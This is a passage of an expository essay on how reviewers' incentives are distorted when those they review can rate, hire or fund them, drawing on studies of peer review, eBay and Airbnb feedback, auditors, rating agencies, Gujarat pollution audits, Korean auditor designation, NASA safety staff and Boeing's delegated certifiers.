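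A reviewer could also raise her ratings by writing more. Goldberg and colleagues lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful, for instance by copying in the paper's abstract and repeating the summary. They randomly assigned 458 outside referees and senior reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 and the originals 3.73. Padding raised scores most on whether the review covered everything it should, although it added no new points. A conference that relied on outside raters could avoid the authors' resentment but still reward length.

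### Retaliation on eBay

Authors and students who rate strict reviewers harshly may do so without any plan, but sellers on the auction site eBay used ratings deliberately. An eBay buyer acts as a reviewer by reporting whether the goods arrived as described. Until May 2008, sellers could also leave negative feedback about buyers. A buyer who received a cracked vase might therefore say nothing, expecting a public complaint to bring one in return.

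*Last Minute Feedback* (Klein, Lambertz and colleagues, 2006) described the concern that many buyers withheld negative feedback because they feared retaliation, and that others gave positive feedback mainly to receive it back. In May 2008, eBay stopped allowing sellers to leave negative feedback. Its explanation, quoted in *Is Ebay right to ban negative feedback?* (Riley, 2008), was that a significant proportion of sellers' negative feedback was retaliation against buyers who had done nothing wrong.

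It is hard to tell from eBay's ordinary ratings whether sellers behaved better after the 2008 rule change, because the change also affected how honestly buyers rated them. But eBay also collected detailed seller ratings, which it published only as moving averages. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) point out that a seller could not identify any one buyer's rating in these averages, so buyers had little to fear from rating honestly even before 2008. Because eBay did not change the detailed rating system, the researchers could use it to compare sellers' conduct before and after the new rule.

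*Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in Anonymous Markets* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2013), an earlier version of the study, followed a large sample of eBay sellers over time. Poorly rated sellers did not leave in greater numbers after the change, but buyers became significantly more satisfied with the sellers who stayed, especially those with poor ratings. The researchers think the sellers were trying harder. This assumes that buyers used the detailed ratings in the same way throughout, which they say the data support. If they are right, the old system not only produced misleading scores but also led to worse service, because sellers could frighten buyers into silence.

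The ban also took away sellers' way of warning others about problems such as a buyer's refusal to pay. A site can instead let both sides rate each other but change what each sees before giving its rating. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) tested such changes in laboratory markets. Feedback became more accurate, participants trusted each other more and trade became more efficient.

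Some marketplaces let traders withdraw negative feedback once they have settled a dispute. This gives each side a reason to post a negative rating and then offer to withdraw it in exchange for a concession. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) found in laboratory markets that the option made conflicts worse and feedback less honest, though buyers who refused such exchanges reduced the damage. The same could happen if a tester's manager lets a developer withdraw a bad appraisal of the tester in return for a closed bug report.

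### Airbnb's hidden reviews

Airbnb changed when guests and hosts could read their reviews of each other. Under the old rules, a review appeared as soon as it was submitted, so whoever reviewed second could respond to a good or bad review with one like it. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, analysed an experiment on stays that ended in May and June 2014. For a randomly chosen group, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had submitted theirs or two weeks had passed since checkout. Guests in this group could no longer punish a host for a bad review, because they had to write their own before seeing the host's.

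Holtz and Fradkin (2020) report in *Tit for Tat?* that guests' one-star ratings of hosts fell by 31 percent, which they attribute to guests retaliating less against hosts who had given them lukewarm reviews. Other reviews became slightly more critical. The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74 to 73 percent, and the share with negative wording rose from 13 to 14 percent. Guests' average rating fell by only 0.25 percent.

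The researchers had expected weaker hosts to lose bookings once ratings became more honest. Mantica explains in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that they found no such effect, perhaps because the ratings had changed so little. The eBay study found a clearer improvement, but eBay had removed the sellers' threat altogether, and the two studies measured different things. Airbnb also employed some of the people who studied its system, including Fradkin, who worked there part-time, though such a modest result does little to make the company look good.

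Fear of retaliation was probably only one reason Airbnb's ratings were so high. People may also dislike harming someone's business. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, ratings rose gradually, and by 2014 about 81 percent were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin note that private feedback, which did not affect freelancers' prospects in the same way, did not rise comparably.

Dissatisfied people may also keep quiet. In another Airbnb experiment, the company offered a $25 coupon to half of a group of guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The coupon increased the number of reviews by 70 percent and cut the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. On average, the guests who had stayed silent were less happy with their stay. An organisation that collects ratings only from volunteers could therefore get unrepresentative results even if every volunteer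 is honest.

Hiding the reviews was an easy way to get more of them. After a guest wrote a review, the host was 74 percent more likely to write one within a day than under the old rules, apparently because hosts wanted to read what the guest said.

### Keeping the information without the threat

Defenders of upward ratings say producers see things nobody else does. A manager rarely sits in on a tense conversation between a tester and a developer, and an editor may not know that a referee's central objection rests on a misreading. Airbnb's reviews show that people do report such details. Fradkin and colleagues list phrases typical of negative reviews, and "rude" appears in guests' reviews of hosts and hosts' reviews of guests, alongside complaints about dirt, noise and smoke.

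The NeurIPS data give a rough idea of how much information there is in authors' ratings. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a simple model in which

rating = *q* + *b* + *e*.

Here *q* is the quality of the review, *b* is the rater's general leniency and *e* is everything else that affected the rating. By their estimates, *q* accounts for about 31 percent of the variation in authors' ratings and 34 percent in other raters' ratings. The comparison probably makes authors' ratings look more reliable than they are, because the model assumes that *e* varies equally for everyone and has no separate term for the verdict. But it suggests that authors' ratings contain some useful information.

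Kaner advises asking programmers specific questions about testers, but specific questions did not remove the bias at NeurIPS. Authors also rated, on five-point scales, whether each review understood the paper, supported its claims, covered the necessary ground and gave constructive feedback. They marked rejecting reviews down by 0.97 to 1.28 points. That gap is at least as large, relative to the length of the scale, as the one in the overall ratings.

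Answers to factual questions are harder to distort. The conference's records show whether a review was late, so nobody has to ask the author. An editor can read a written review to see whether it is insulting. An author who says an objection is unfounded can point to it in the review, and someone independent can check it against the paper. An organisation may need producers' opinions mainly for conduct that leaves no record, such as a tester's behaviour in meetings.

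Timing can also help. A conference could show authors the referee's summary and questions, ask for a rating, and only then reveal the criticisms and verdict. Authors could still judge whether the referee understood the paper, but would lose most of the opportunity for revenge. They could not rate objections they had not yet seen, and the questions might give the verdict away. This approach also suits people who deal with each other only once. A developer who rates a tester every December has had all year to learn how strict the tester is.

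Another remedy is to adjust the ratings for the verdict. Suppose one referee recommends rejecting 80 percent of her papers and an equally good referee recommends rejecting 20 percent. If authors rate rejections 1.4 points lower, the strict referee's average will be 0.84 points below the lenient one's. That is more than the typical difference in quality between reviews, which is about 0.76 points (one standard deviation) in the NeurIPS model. The conference could instead compare each referee's rejections with other referees' rejections, and her acceptances with their acceptances. On average, she would then lose nothing by being strict, although a particularly angry author could still lower her score.

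Publishing only averages, as eBay did with its detailed ratings, protects raters by making them harder to identify. This works less well in small groups, such as three developers rating one tester, and it does not protect a reviewer who is strict with everyone.

People with no stake in the verdict can also rate reviews. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers sent referees a made-up medical paper with known flaws. Editors' ratings of the reviews were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each referee reported, so independent ratings can partly reflect how many faults a reviewer finds. But they cost more than authors' ratings, and the padding experiment showed that longer reviews get higher ratings from independent raters too.

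A cheaper arrangement would use a producer's low rating only as a reason for someone independent to read the review. The reviewer would face consequences only if that person found something wrong with it. This would still use most of what the producer knows. But the inquiry must not become a punishment, as open complaints did for the Los Angeles police, so a referee or tester would need to keep her pay, assignments and prospects until it was over.

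## Reviewers chosen and paid by the firms they review

A producer that hires its own reviewer can show displeasure without a rating form, by hiring someone else next year. Companies choose and pay their auditors, bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and motorists choose the garage that tests their exhaust. The reviewer usually knows its fee for the current job before it reports, but reporting a fault puts its later fees at risk.

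### What a client is worth

Two 1981 papers by Linda DeAngelo, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* and *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation*, explain why those later fees matter so much. When a client switches auditors, the new auditor has to spend time learning the client's business and records, and the client's staff have to explain everything again. The current auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than the audit costs without losing the client, but earns this extra profit only while the client stays.

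In an example with invented numbers, an audit costs the auditor 200 a year, plus 100 in the first year for learning the books. Changing auditors costs the client 10 in staff time, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Competing auditors will offer the first year for 200, at a loss of 100, because they can charge 210 in every later year. An extra 10 a year forever is worth 100 today, which covers the loss. The client has no reason to leave, since switching would also cost 210, made up of the new auditor's fee of 200 and 10 in staff time.

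Regulators worried that auditors who bid so low at the start would depend on their clients. DeAngelo replied that nothing the auditor later reports can change the first-year loss. The auditor has a reason to please the client because of the 100 still to come.

Suppose the auditor now finds a serious misstatement. An adverse report loses the client half the time, so it costs the auditor 50 on average. A false clean report keeps the client, but 5 percent of the time someone exposes it. If exposure costs the auditor *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost business, honesty pays only when

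0.05 × *L* > 0.5 × 100,

that is, when *L* is above 1,000, or ten times what the client is worth.

The 5 percent is plausible. Lee (2026) reports in *Supervisor to shorten review cycle for listed companies* that South Korea's financial supervisor reviews listed companies' accounts on a 20-year cycle, or about 5 percent of them a year, and plans to shorten the cycle. The true chance of exposure could be lower, because a review can miss a misstatement, or higher, because a bankruptcy or a whistleblower can reveal one without a review. If the chance doubled to 10 percent, a loss of 500 would be enough to keep the auditor honest.

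DeAngelo concluded that large auditors should be more trustworthy. An auditor with 40 other clients, each worth 100, loses 1,000 if exposure drives away a quarter of them. One with five other clients can lose at most 500 from clients leaving, so it does better by passing the misstatement unless courts or regulators add a heavy penalty.

Arthur Andersen's conduct at Waste Management fits this argument badly. Andersen was one of the largest audit firms in the world and had many other clients to lose, but its lead partner's pay depended partly on what the firm billed Waste Management. If a thousand partners share a loss equally, each bears a thousandth of it, while the partner in charge may lose much of his income if his main client leaves. A large firm is safer only if partners with less at stake in the client are able and willing to overrule the partner in charge, which did not happen at Andersen.

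There is little direct evidence on how auditors are affected by who hires and fires them. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, cite only a laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike (2004). Participants playing auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, hired and fired them.

### Shopping for a lenient reviewer

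DeAngelo's auditor knows that the clean report is false, but *The Credit Ratings Game* (Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, 2012) showed that ratings can mislead investors even when every rating agency reports what it believes. In the model, a company that wants to sell bonds sees an agency's rating before deciding whether to buy it, and can try another agency if it dislikes the result. Some investors allow for this shopping around, while others take the published rating at face value.

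To see how much this can matter, imagine honest reviewers who each catch 80 percent of faulty products and never reject a sound one. If there is only one reviewer, 20 percent of faulty products get a clean report. If a producer can approach three reviewers and publish the best verdict, the share rises to

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent,

and with five reviewers it is 67 percent. When half of all products are faulty, the chance that a product with a clean report has a fault is 17 percent with one reviewer and 33 percent with the best of three. These figures assume that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Shopping around gains the producer less if all the reviewers tend to overlook the same faults.

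A market can work worse with two rating agencies than with one. Strict reviewers also lose business, which gives them a reason to relax their standards. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro predict that agencies will inflate ratings most during booms, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely to damage an agency's reputation.

Paying reviewers before they reach a conclusion removes part of the problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and the rating agencies that required upfront payment. The agency then gets its fee whatever rating it gives, but it may still soften the rating to win the next contract. Producers could also be required to disclose every reviewer they approached, which would help wary investors more than trusting ones.

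Rating agencies often reply that their business depends on their good name. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, examined when this is enough to keep them honest. In their model, some agencies always tell the truth and others do so only when it is profitable. Investors cannot tell the two apart, so they judge an agency by its record. Concern for reputation keeps an opportunistic agency honest if a large enough share of its income comes from work other than rating complex products, because a scandal would endanger that income too.

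If the agency earns most of its income from complex products, it will sometimes be too lax. Once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating, because investors' trust makes a false rating valuable to the issuer. A long clean record is therefore weak protection against a reviewer that earns nearly everything from one kind of client. The three economists suggested that a trading platform, rather than the issuer, should choose and pay the agency.

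### Bond ratings and vehicle tests

Rating agencies once charged investors to read their ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard and Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two arrangements using the years in between. It looks at corporate bonds that both agencies had rated, so that a change in the economy or in the quality of new bonds would affect both ratings.

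Until 1974, investors paid Standard and Poor's, and its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. After issuers began paying, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The higher ratings were not necessarily wrong, but ratings rose only for bonds where the agency could expect larger fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker. If Standard and Poor's had simply come to agree with Moody's methods, its ratings of other bonds would probably have changed too.

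Other research on ratings has found similar results. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared one agency paid by issuers with another paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, compared how two teams within a single agency judged bundled debts. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted which ratings the agency later had to cut. This suggests that some of the generous ratings were also inaccurate.

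Garages that test vehicle emissions have a similar conflict of interest. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Regulations limited how far the garages could compete on price. Garages with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

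Nobody retested the cars, so the study cannot identify which passes were false. The number of nearby garages was also not random, though differences between neighbourhoods alone would not as easily explain why garages lost customers whose cars they failed. Motorists are an extreme kind of client because they get the same certificate from a careful garage as from a careless one, whereas a bond issuer gains something from using an agency that investors respect. A garage's reputation with customers therefore encourages leniency, and only the authorities can counteract this.

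### The Gujarat trial

Unlike the bond and vehicle studies, a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat included an independent measurement of what the reviewers should have reported. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a certified audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and the chimneys, and report to the plant and to the state's pollution control board. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

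These safeguards evidently weren't working. Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors must have been skipping measurements. There was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but a plant could easily find a cheaper auditor who would report that it met the standard.

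The researchers and the board tried new terms on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and left the rest under the old system. At the chosen plants they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
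- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants audited under the old terms. Auditors had reported 7 percent of those plants as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the rechecks found 59 percent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the rechecks. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors had reported, so the auditors had apparently written down a safe number without measuring anything.

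Across all pollutants, auditors under the old terms falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued under the new terms. At those plants, 39 percent of the auditors' readings for particles fell just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent of readings in the rechecks.

Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both the old and the new terms at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new terms than at one under the old terms. Better auditors choosing to join the trial cannot explain a difference within one firm. Extra income alone cannot explain it either, because a richer firm could have afforded better work at all its plants.

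The auditors' reports used in this comparison also depend on how much the plants actually polluted. Comparing the reports with rechecks avoids that problem. Across all firms, the new terms reduced the average understatement by nearly 70 percent, or 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Within the same firms, the reduction was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10, so it could be due to chance. The evidence that auditors became more honest is strong, but the within-firm comparison, the most careful version of the test, had too few readings to be conclusive.

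Plants under the new terms also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of it, and limiting their influence reduces the overall difference to between 0.11 and 0.14.

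The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution slightly above the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time, compared with more than 70 percent when pollution was over ten times the limit. If the board had never punished anyone, accurate audits would probably have changed little.

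Every plant under the new terms received all of the changes, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would want a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. An auditor with higher pay and no rechecks could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant as a side payment. An auditor assigned at random but paid the old price couldn't afford to take the measurements.

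Two findings give clues about the separate effects. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, while the other plants showed no similar jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old terms, perhaps because they now expected rechecks there too. The researchers had not randomised either change, so another cause is possible.

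They estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. They also warned that the results might fade after two years, for instance if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

The state appears to have kept at least the random assignment. J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded, has reported that the pollution control board included it in new audit guidelines in 2015. It is less clear how much of the rest the state kept, which matters because the trial tested the four changes only as a package.

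### South Korea's designated auditors

South Korea has tried assigning reviewers on a much larger scale, for company accounts. After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding, the country passed a new audit law, which took effect in 2018. Under its "periodic designation" rule, a listed company that has chosen its own auditors for six years must accept an auditor named by the regulator for the next three. The rule also covers some large unlisted companies run by their owners. The first designations covered the 2020 accounts.

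Korea had earlier made companies replace their auditor every six years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System*. That rule ended long relationships but still let the company choose the next auditor. Designation also takes away that choice for three years. In the sixth year that a company chooses its own auditor, the auditor has no fee from the following year to protect, and it knows that another auditor will soon examine the same accounts. The designated auditor can be strict without losing the client during its three years.

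The Korean rule leaves out most of what the researchers did in Gujarat. The company signs a contract with the designated auditor and pays it directly, and the auditor earns no bonus for accuracy. Independent rechecks are rare because the supervisor works on a 20-year cycle. Korea has therefore been testing assignment largely without the other Gujarat measures, and Duflo and colleagues expected assignment alone to be a weak remedy.

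Audits are not routinely rechecked, so researchers have to judge them indirectly. They often measure discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that rests on accounting judgements and that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's circumstances. Large discretionary accruals may mean that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

Before the new rule, Korean regulators named auditors for certain companies, and *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) concluded that this might improve audits of companies that try to manage their earnings. Early research on the new rule also looked favourable, as discretionary accruals fell sharply and auditors made more corrections. According to Asia Business Daily's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, companies disputed this reading, saying that designated auditors might just be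 insisting on the most conventional treatment of each item and that the extra corrections could reflect excessive caution. Their objection is reasonable, because an auditor who rejects legitimate judgements is raising false alarms, which can look like better auditing in these data.

More recent results are less favourable. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) followed listed companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that audit quality fell significantly after designation. It improved only where the previous auditor had served for at least six years. The rule counts six years of free choice even if the company changed auditors during that time. The study recommends applying it only to companies that kept the same auditor throughout.

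This pattern makes sense if designation helps by ending a relationship that may have become too comfortable, but hurts by discarding what the old auditor had learned about the company. An auditor who had arrived only two years before had probably not become too comfortable. But if so, the benefit might come from replacing the auditor, regardless of who chooses the new one. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reported that companies made this argument in 2023 in reply to findings by the Korean Accounting Association. To settle it, researchers would need to compare designated companies with similar ones that had to change auditors but could pick the replacement.

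*Audit Quality of Periodically Designated and Freely Contracting Companies* found no significant difference in audit quality between companies that changed auditors because their designation ended and those that changed for other reasons. Designated companies had better audits when their own internal control staff were more experienced, so audit quality seems to depend partly on what the new auditor can learn from the company.

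#### Fees and fit

The average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021 (roughly $110,000 to $250,000), according to Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views*. Designation probably caused some of the increase, since a company with a designated auditor cannot threaten to switch to another. But the wider reform also introduced standard audit hours, so auditors were expected to do more work.

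Once companies could choose again, auditors competed for them on price. Kwon's *Big Four finish contest for large clients* described the competition over the 2026 accounts as the fiercest yet, with Hyundai Motor, SK and other large groups all choosing auditors. Asia Today's *Supervisor warns audit firms on low bids* cited the supervisor's figures, which show listed companies' average fee falling from 265 million won in 2023 to 246 million in 2026. DeAngelo's theory predicts that auditors will bid low to win a client's later business. The supervisor is concerned that auditors are also cutting staff and hours, and it has promised an immediate review wherever hours fall too far without good reason.

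AI may be adding to the pressure. SBS's *Tighter reviews for companies whose audit hours plunge* reported in October 2026 that experts blamed the lower fees partly on companies demanding discounts because their auditors now use AI. Audit firms told the supervisor that checking the AI's work still takes considerable staff time.

Asia Business Daily's *FSS Notifies Designated Auditors to 1,469 Companies... 55% Decrease in Re-designation Requests* reports a survey of 156 newly designated companies, which objected to high fees and unreasonable requests for documents, and saw little improvement in quality. They also described disputes between their old and new auditors about the accounts. Foreign investment banks, Korean pension funds and rating agencies viewed the designation system more positively.

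Each group's view fits its interests. Companies pay for the audit and answer the auditor's questions, while investors rely on the result and pay only indirectly. A dispute between the old and new auditors is a nuisance for the company, but it may be the first sign that the old auditor let a problem pass. But some of the complaints are probably fair. A financial auditor has far more to learn about a client than someone measuring smoke from a chimney, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggested longer assignments for financial audits.

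The regulator has made the system more flexible. In the first year of designation, a company may ask once for another audit firm, from the same size group or a higher or lower one. It can also object if the designated firm lacks expertise in its industry, as Yang explains in *Supervisor gives 1,193 companies notice of designated auditors*. A company that can ask only once has much less room to shop for a lenient firm than one that chooses freely.

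Since May 2025, companies with good oversight of their accounts have been able to postpone designation for three years. They need 800 out of 1,000 points, of which up to 300 are for the independence of their audit function. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Periodic Designation System' Grace Period Criteria Revealed... 35-40 Sites Likely to Pass*, 749 listed companies had the audit committee required to apply, but only 35 to 40 were likely to pass. The chance to postpone designation gives other companies a reason to improve their oversight, but a company can perhaps raise its score by adopting procedures that look independent without changing who influences the auditor.

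#### A rule under review

In 2023 the Korean Accounting Association proposed letting companies choose their auditors for nine years instead of six, having found no difference in audit quality between the two. Others suggested keeping the six years and shortening designation to two. The regulator was still undecided that March, but Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* said the rule was likely to survive, partly because there was too little research to justify a change.

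Auditor designation was still in force in late 2026. In October the supervisor told 1,193 companies that they would have designated auditors for 2027, including 404 under the periodic rule, 92 of them new. The others were designated for specific reasons, such as repeated losses or plans to list on the stock exchange. Regulators had announced earlier in the year that they would expand designation as part of a plan to improve audits, according to Forvis Mazars' *Korean insights & regulatory updates*.

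Edaily's *Regulator examines low-fee audits ahead of full review of designation* (2026) reported on 30 November that the authorities would reconsider the periodic rule from scratch starting in 2027. Studies had found that fees rose considerably but had not confirmed that quality improved. The review could produce better evidence if the supervisor rechecked a random sample of designated and freely chosen audits and directly counted what the auditors missed.

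## Quality assurance inside one organisation

A safety engineer or software tester who checks colleagues' work has no client to lose, but the department under review may still control the reviewer's budget, deadlines or promotion.

Appraisals and promotions mostly affect whether reviewers report the faults they find, while budgets affect how many faults they find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety office with ten engineers finds 80 percent of faults, one with five finds 50 percent, and both report everything they find. If the project under review will pay for only five engineers, the share of missed faults rises from 20 to 50 percent. Nobody has hidden anything, so an investigator looking for suppressed findings would find none.

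### NASA's safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew, because a sealed joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. On the evening before the launch, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center held a teleconference with Thiokol, which made the boosters, and nobody thought to invite a safety or quality engineer.

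At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the shuttle for flight. NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for 25 percent of his time and the other for 10 percent.

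Much of what the Commission describes is a failure by safety staff to look for problems, although these arrangements could have frightened them into silence. NASA found damage to the seals in this type of joint on only one of the shuttle's first nine flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth to Challenger's last. Marshall's quality director admitted that his staff had the data and that the trend would have been obvious if anyone had put the figures together. Problem reports still listed the joint as having a reliable backup seal years after NASA had reclassified it as having none. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center himself submitted a change that ended the requirement to report many flight safety problems to the programme's managers there. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

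A lack of money and standing could explain these lapses, but so could ordinary carelessness. The evidence that warnings did not reach senior managers is clearer. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, gathered estimates of the chance that the main engines would make a mission fail, and published them in an appendix to its report. Engineers at Marshall put the chance at 1 in 300, while the NASA managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. He may have been too pessimistic, since the main engines never destroyed a shuttle in 135 flights, but the managers' figure was more than 300 times lower than their own engineers' figure.

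The Commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to the head of NASA, hold authority across the agency and be independent of the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up a headquarters office that July. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the new office never had direct authority, and that safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors had pointed out the funding problem in 1990, but NASA did not centralise the budget.

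The Board was investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in February 2003 after insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. By then, shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the NASA centres, and the amount they bought depended on their budget. One safety official at Johnson Space Center held four roles for the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. He ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the shuttle programme on safety, so he was partly reviewing his own work.

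According to the Board, safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's decisions or argue in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. It concluded that cost and schedule pressure could easily influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. This is plausible, but the Board inferred it from the organisation's structure. Shuttle managers had seen foam strikes for 22 years and had come to treat them as a maintenance problem, and a safety office with its own budget might have done the same.

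### The shuttle's software verifiers

Feynman thought much more highly of the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. Programmers tested each new line of code, then larger sections and finally the complete system. A separate group then tested the finished product as a customer would, taking what Feynman called an "adversary attitude" towards the developers. This group had found errors only about six times in the history of the software. Each time, the staff carefully studied how the error had arisen.

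The software verifiers worked for IBM, the contractor that wrote the software, according to the National Research Council's *Independent Verification and Validation for Space Shuttle Flight Software* (1992). IBM had as much reason to want the software approved as Marshall had to want its boosters approved, so independence does not explain the verifiers' success.

The verifiers also ran their own tests, so they did not have to rely on the developers' account of the code, and the developers found it hard to defend a program that had failed a test. NASA judged the safety of the software by how it performed in these tests. Marshall's safety staff could not insist on anything comparable, and managers decided to launch Challenger without involving them.

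Expectations may also have mattered. In *Feynman on actual Quality "Assurance"*, the programmer and blogger apenwarr (2007) writes that when he set testers against developers, the developers tested less and the two sides argued about what counted as a bug. At NASA, he says, developers expected the verifiers to find nothing, and any bug found at that stage meant something had gone wrong in development. This is one practitioner's opinion, although it fits Feynman's description. Treating each late bug as a serious failure could also have given IBM a reason to play bugs down.

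The count of six errors does not show how many the verifiers missed. In May 1988, NASA hired an outside company, Intermetrics, to check the software again, and by 1992 its checkers had written or prompted 37 error reports. Twelve described faults that could have destroyed a shuttle or killed its crew in some circumstances, however unlikely, and one of these could have shut down all the main engines. The existing checks had not caught them. Some of the faults may have been new, because NASA had kept changing the software, but IBM's process was evidently less reliable than Feynman believed.

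The outside checkers also depended on the programme they reviewed. The shuttle office had already cut their number from 40 to 24, and planned to end their work by October 1992 to save $3.2 million a year. NASA was then spending well over $100 million a year on maintaining and upgrading the software. The office agreed that the checks had been valuable but thought the software was now mature enough to do without them. Six years earlier, Feynman had objected to a similar argument for cutting tests.

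The National Research Council committee advised NASA to keep the checks, even though the terms of its review prevented it from assessing how well Intermetrics had performed. The shuttle office could have wanted to drop the checks without resenting the checkers, because doing so would have saved the $3.2 million immediately, and nobody could point to an accident that the checks had prevented.

### Boeing's delegated certifiers

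The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers certify much of their own work. A company with an Organization Designation Authorization, which Boeing has held since 2009, appoints a unit of employees to make technical findings and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf. An expert panel describes the rules in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Boeing pays the employees in its unit, but while doing this work they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it.

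On large aircraft, manufacturers' units routinely do more than 90 percent of the certification work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*. The Senate Commerce Committee described an employee with conflicting roles, who tested General Electric engines for the FAA and was also responsible for preparing those engines to pass.

Delegation came under scrutiny after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Fortune (2024) reports that critics in Congress accused managers of unduly pressuring employees to approve work for the FAA. Aviación al Día (2021) reports that Boeing employees signed off on the final design of the flight-control system implicated in the crashes, after a redesign made it significantly riskier. The signatures alone do not show whether these employees recognised the danger and gave in to pressure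 or failed to see it.

Members of Boeing's unit answered three surveys about pressure. Boeing conducted the first, the FAA conducted the second through interviews, and Integrity Lab, a firm that studies corporate culture, conducted the third at Boeing's request.

| Survey | People asked | Replies | Reported interference or a lack of independence | Feared retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | About 1,000 | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
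| FAA, 2021 | 32 of about 1,400 | 32 people | 35% (11 people) | No figure published |
| Integrity Lab, 2022 | About 1,000 | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |

The fall from 40.1 to 13.9 percent is large, but the two results are not strictly comparable because Integrity Lab had worked with the FAA on new questions. Fear of retaliation fell less. Employees may stay cautious long after managers stop interfering, especially if they are unsure the change will last. Aviation Week also noted that Boeing seemed to be sorting answers by location and type of job. This can show where the problems are, but it may worry a respondent who is the only person in that job at a small site.

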